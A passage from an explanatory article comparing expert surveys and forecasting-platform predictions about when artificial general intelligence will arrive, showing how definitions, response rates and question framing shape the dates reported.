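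Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the claims that AGI exists as a sign of continuing disagreement about its definition and maturity. The Cybernews definition is open to interpretation because it uses the phrases "a wide range" and "well-trained". Researchers might disagree, for example, about whether coding, translation and mathematics are a wide enough range, or whether the system must also be able to run a project.

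### Whether current methods will lead to AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Fortune (2025) presented this result as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. However, the survey question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was only about scaling them up. A researcher who expected AGI to come from LLMs plus one new idea could also have answered "unlikely". Since the survey, developers have changed their methods as well as scaling up, so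 the 76% could be right about scaling even if Astra were AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, but only 31% chose embodied AI, which studies systems with bodies. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. AAAI warns about this self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

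### Every task and every job

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

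The group asked respondents to estimate the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

When the group asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2098, which is 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, in which the 2,778 respondents' forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a larger gap of 69 years.

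These answers are hard to reconcile. A job is made up of tasks, so the date when machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people should be no later than the date when they can do every task. AI Impacts isn't sure why the dates differ so much, but thinks its definitions and the way it framed the questions may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate pieces of work, such as drafting a lease, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a priest, whom they can't imagine a machine replacing. Anyone who quotes 2042, the date for tasks, as the experts' date for human-level AI should also mention 2098, the date for jobs.

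### A forecast of other people's opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have very good records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. Its latest results on AGI, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, come from a survey run between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

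The institute used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute then asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If the panel agrees, the median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

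The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which would be around 2057 or 2058 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't have to come from the same people.)

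Asking about a future majority helps by specifying who will decide whether AGI exists. But a system could meet the definition for years before most of the panel accepted it, and the majority could also be wrong.

In an earlier survey, the institute asked experts a related question about what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a particular scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute mistakenly reported as the probability of the scenario. If every expert expects 23% of the panel to choose a scenario, they might all be certain that most of the panel won't. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake, and the institute has since corrected its wording. One reader defends asking people about others' opinions, because it can get more honest answers than asking for their own.

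The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a similar question in autumn 2023. Of 231 experts, 45% thought a scientific consensus that AGI had been achieved was likely by 2040, and 49% thought it unlikely. Even an expert who answered "likely" could still think that AGI will arrive long before scientists agree that it has.

### How definitions change the dates

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about general AI that show how much depends on the definition. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to

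- pass a text-based Turing test
- score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns are hard to interpret without common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms in the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and both sides can send images and audio. It must also score well on exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

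On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the first definition (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the second (about 1,900). Astra came out several weeks later, so these medians don't reflect its results.

A single forecaster could give both dates without changing her mind about AI, because a definition is met only when every condition on its list is met. Suppose she expects a system to finish the Atari game in 2028, after passing everything else on the first list, and robots to be able to build the car in 2032, after AI has met the other conditions on the second list. Her forecasts would be 2028 for the first definition and 2032 for the second, a four-year gap that comes entirely from the definitions.

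Long lists of conditions also lead to later forecasts, because every condition has to be met. If the long conversation and the model car each have a 50% chance of being achieved by 2032, and the two are independent, the chance of achieving both by then is only 25%. A forecaster who gives 2032 for each should give a later date for both.

The table compares the definitions and answers from all these sources.

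| Who asked | What has to exist | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybernews | A system as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22.3% say it already exists |
| Metaculus, weak version | One system that passes four tests of conversation, language, mathematics and game play | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger version | One system that passes harder tests, including one with a robot | Median of October 2032 |
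| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A system that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, and a majority of the panel who agree that it exists | 80% chance before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that can automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

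The surveys asked different groups of people, so the definitions of AGI can't explain every difference between the dates. But many of the answers are compatible. Someone who thinks Astra is as good as a well-trained person at many kinds of work, but worse than a good therapist or a good head of department, could tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell the Forecasting Research Institute that it is decades away.

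### Who answered, and when

A survey with a 10% response rate can be far off if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. Suppose 22% of respondents say AGI exists. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from about 2%, if none of the others agree, to about 92%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not rule them out. After the 2023 survey, AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, although people in the same group can still differ in how interested they are in AGI.

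The direction of any bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts, however, thinks its own sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. Those researchers may know the most about the newest models, but they also have more to gain from those models' success.

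Most of the surveys are also too old to show what experts think of current systems. AAAI published its results in March 2025, and AI Impacts collected its answers three months earlier, so none of their respondents had used GPT-5 or Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in May 2026, when the best published score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games was still below 1%. Of the surveys here, only the Cybernews poll took place after Astra's release.

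### Experts have underestimated benchmark progress

In the same survey, the institute asked how long a software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview version of Claude Mythos, which was already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

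The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the record doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028, closer to that date than the experts' median, and the public's was 2037.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

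Forecasts of achievements in mathematics varied widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If it is correct, AI solved the problem about 14 years before the deadline. That would be some evidence for the more confident group, but it wouldn't show that 30% was a bad estimate, since things with a 30% chance happen quite often.

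AI Impacts' dates have also moved earlier in each of the last three rounds. Three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence of bias. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. But the groups were reacting to many of the same events, so their revisions aren't independent. The review concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and that they neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor show that it will.

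Experts can underestimate benchmark progress without underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. They could be too pessimistic about software tasks and still be right that AI won't be able to do therapy or management for decades. The gap between GPT-5's results on short documents and on whole freelance projects is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Still, if a panel's short-term forecasts underestimate progress, its date of 2050 deserves less confidence.

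### What the letters stand for

Todd estimates that about 70% of people at the field's largest conference could say what "AGI" stands for, compared with 10% of the general public. The conference figure appears to come from an informal survey by the blogger nablatheta, who describes in *My hobby* asking 38 people at NeurIPS in 2024 what the letters stood for. Only 63% knew, while a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

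The blogger repeated the survey in 2025 with 115 people, and Todd's 70% may come from that larger sample. It is compatible with the earlier 63%, since that result from a random sample of 38 is consistent with a true share of about 47% to 77%. The source of Todd's 10% for the public is less certain. The blogger wrote only that early results from asking strangers suggested a figure that would round down to 0%.

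The survey shows that even at an AI conference, it isn't safe to ask about "AGI" without explaining the term, though people who don't know the abbreviation may still understand the idea, especially if they work in another language. For a poll of Americans, the blogger therefore described superhuman AI instead of using the abbreviation. In mid-2025, 25% of respondents thought it would be possible at some point, and about half a year later 35% did.

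### What experts' answers can tell us

Surveys are good evidence of how specialists use the word AGI and what they expect. The Cybernews poll shows that in October 2026 at least some publishing researchers were willing to apply the word to existing systems, though most respondents were not. The poll can't establish whether Astra can learn a job over six months.

Expert opinion can be good evidence about a system's abilities when the experts have examined it. If 100 engineers have inspected a bridge and 90 say it will hold a 40-tonne lorry, a driver has good reason to believe them. But an AI researcher may work on image compression and use Astra only to tidy up code. Although she knows far more than most people about how such models work, she may know less than a bookkeeper about whether Astra can be trusted with a set of accounts.

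A more useful survey would ask researchers which model they had used, what tasks they had given it, and how often they had to step in. It would also ask them to judge that model against two or three definitions of AGI. If one researcher called Astra AGI and another did not, but both said it met the Cybernews definition and not the Forecasting Research Institute's, they would agree about Astra and disagree only about what "AGI" means.
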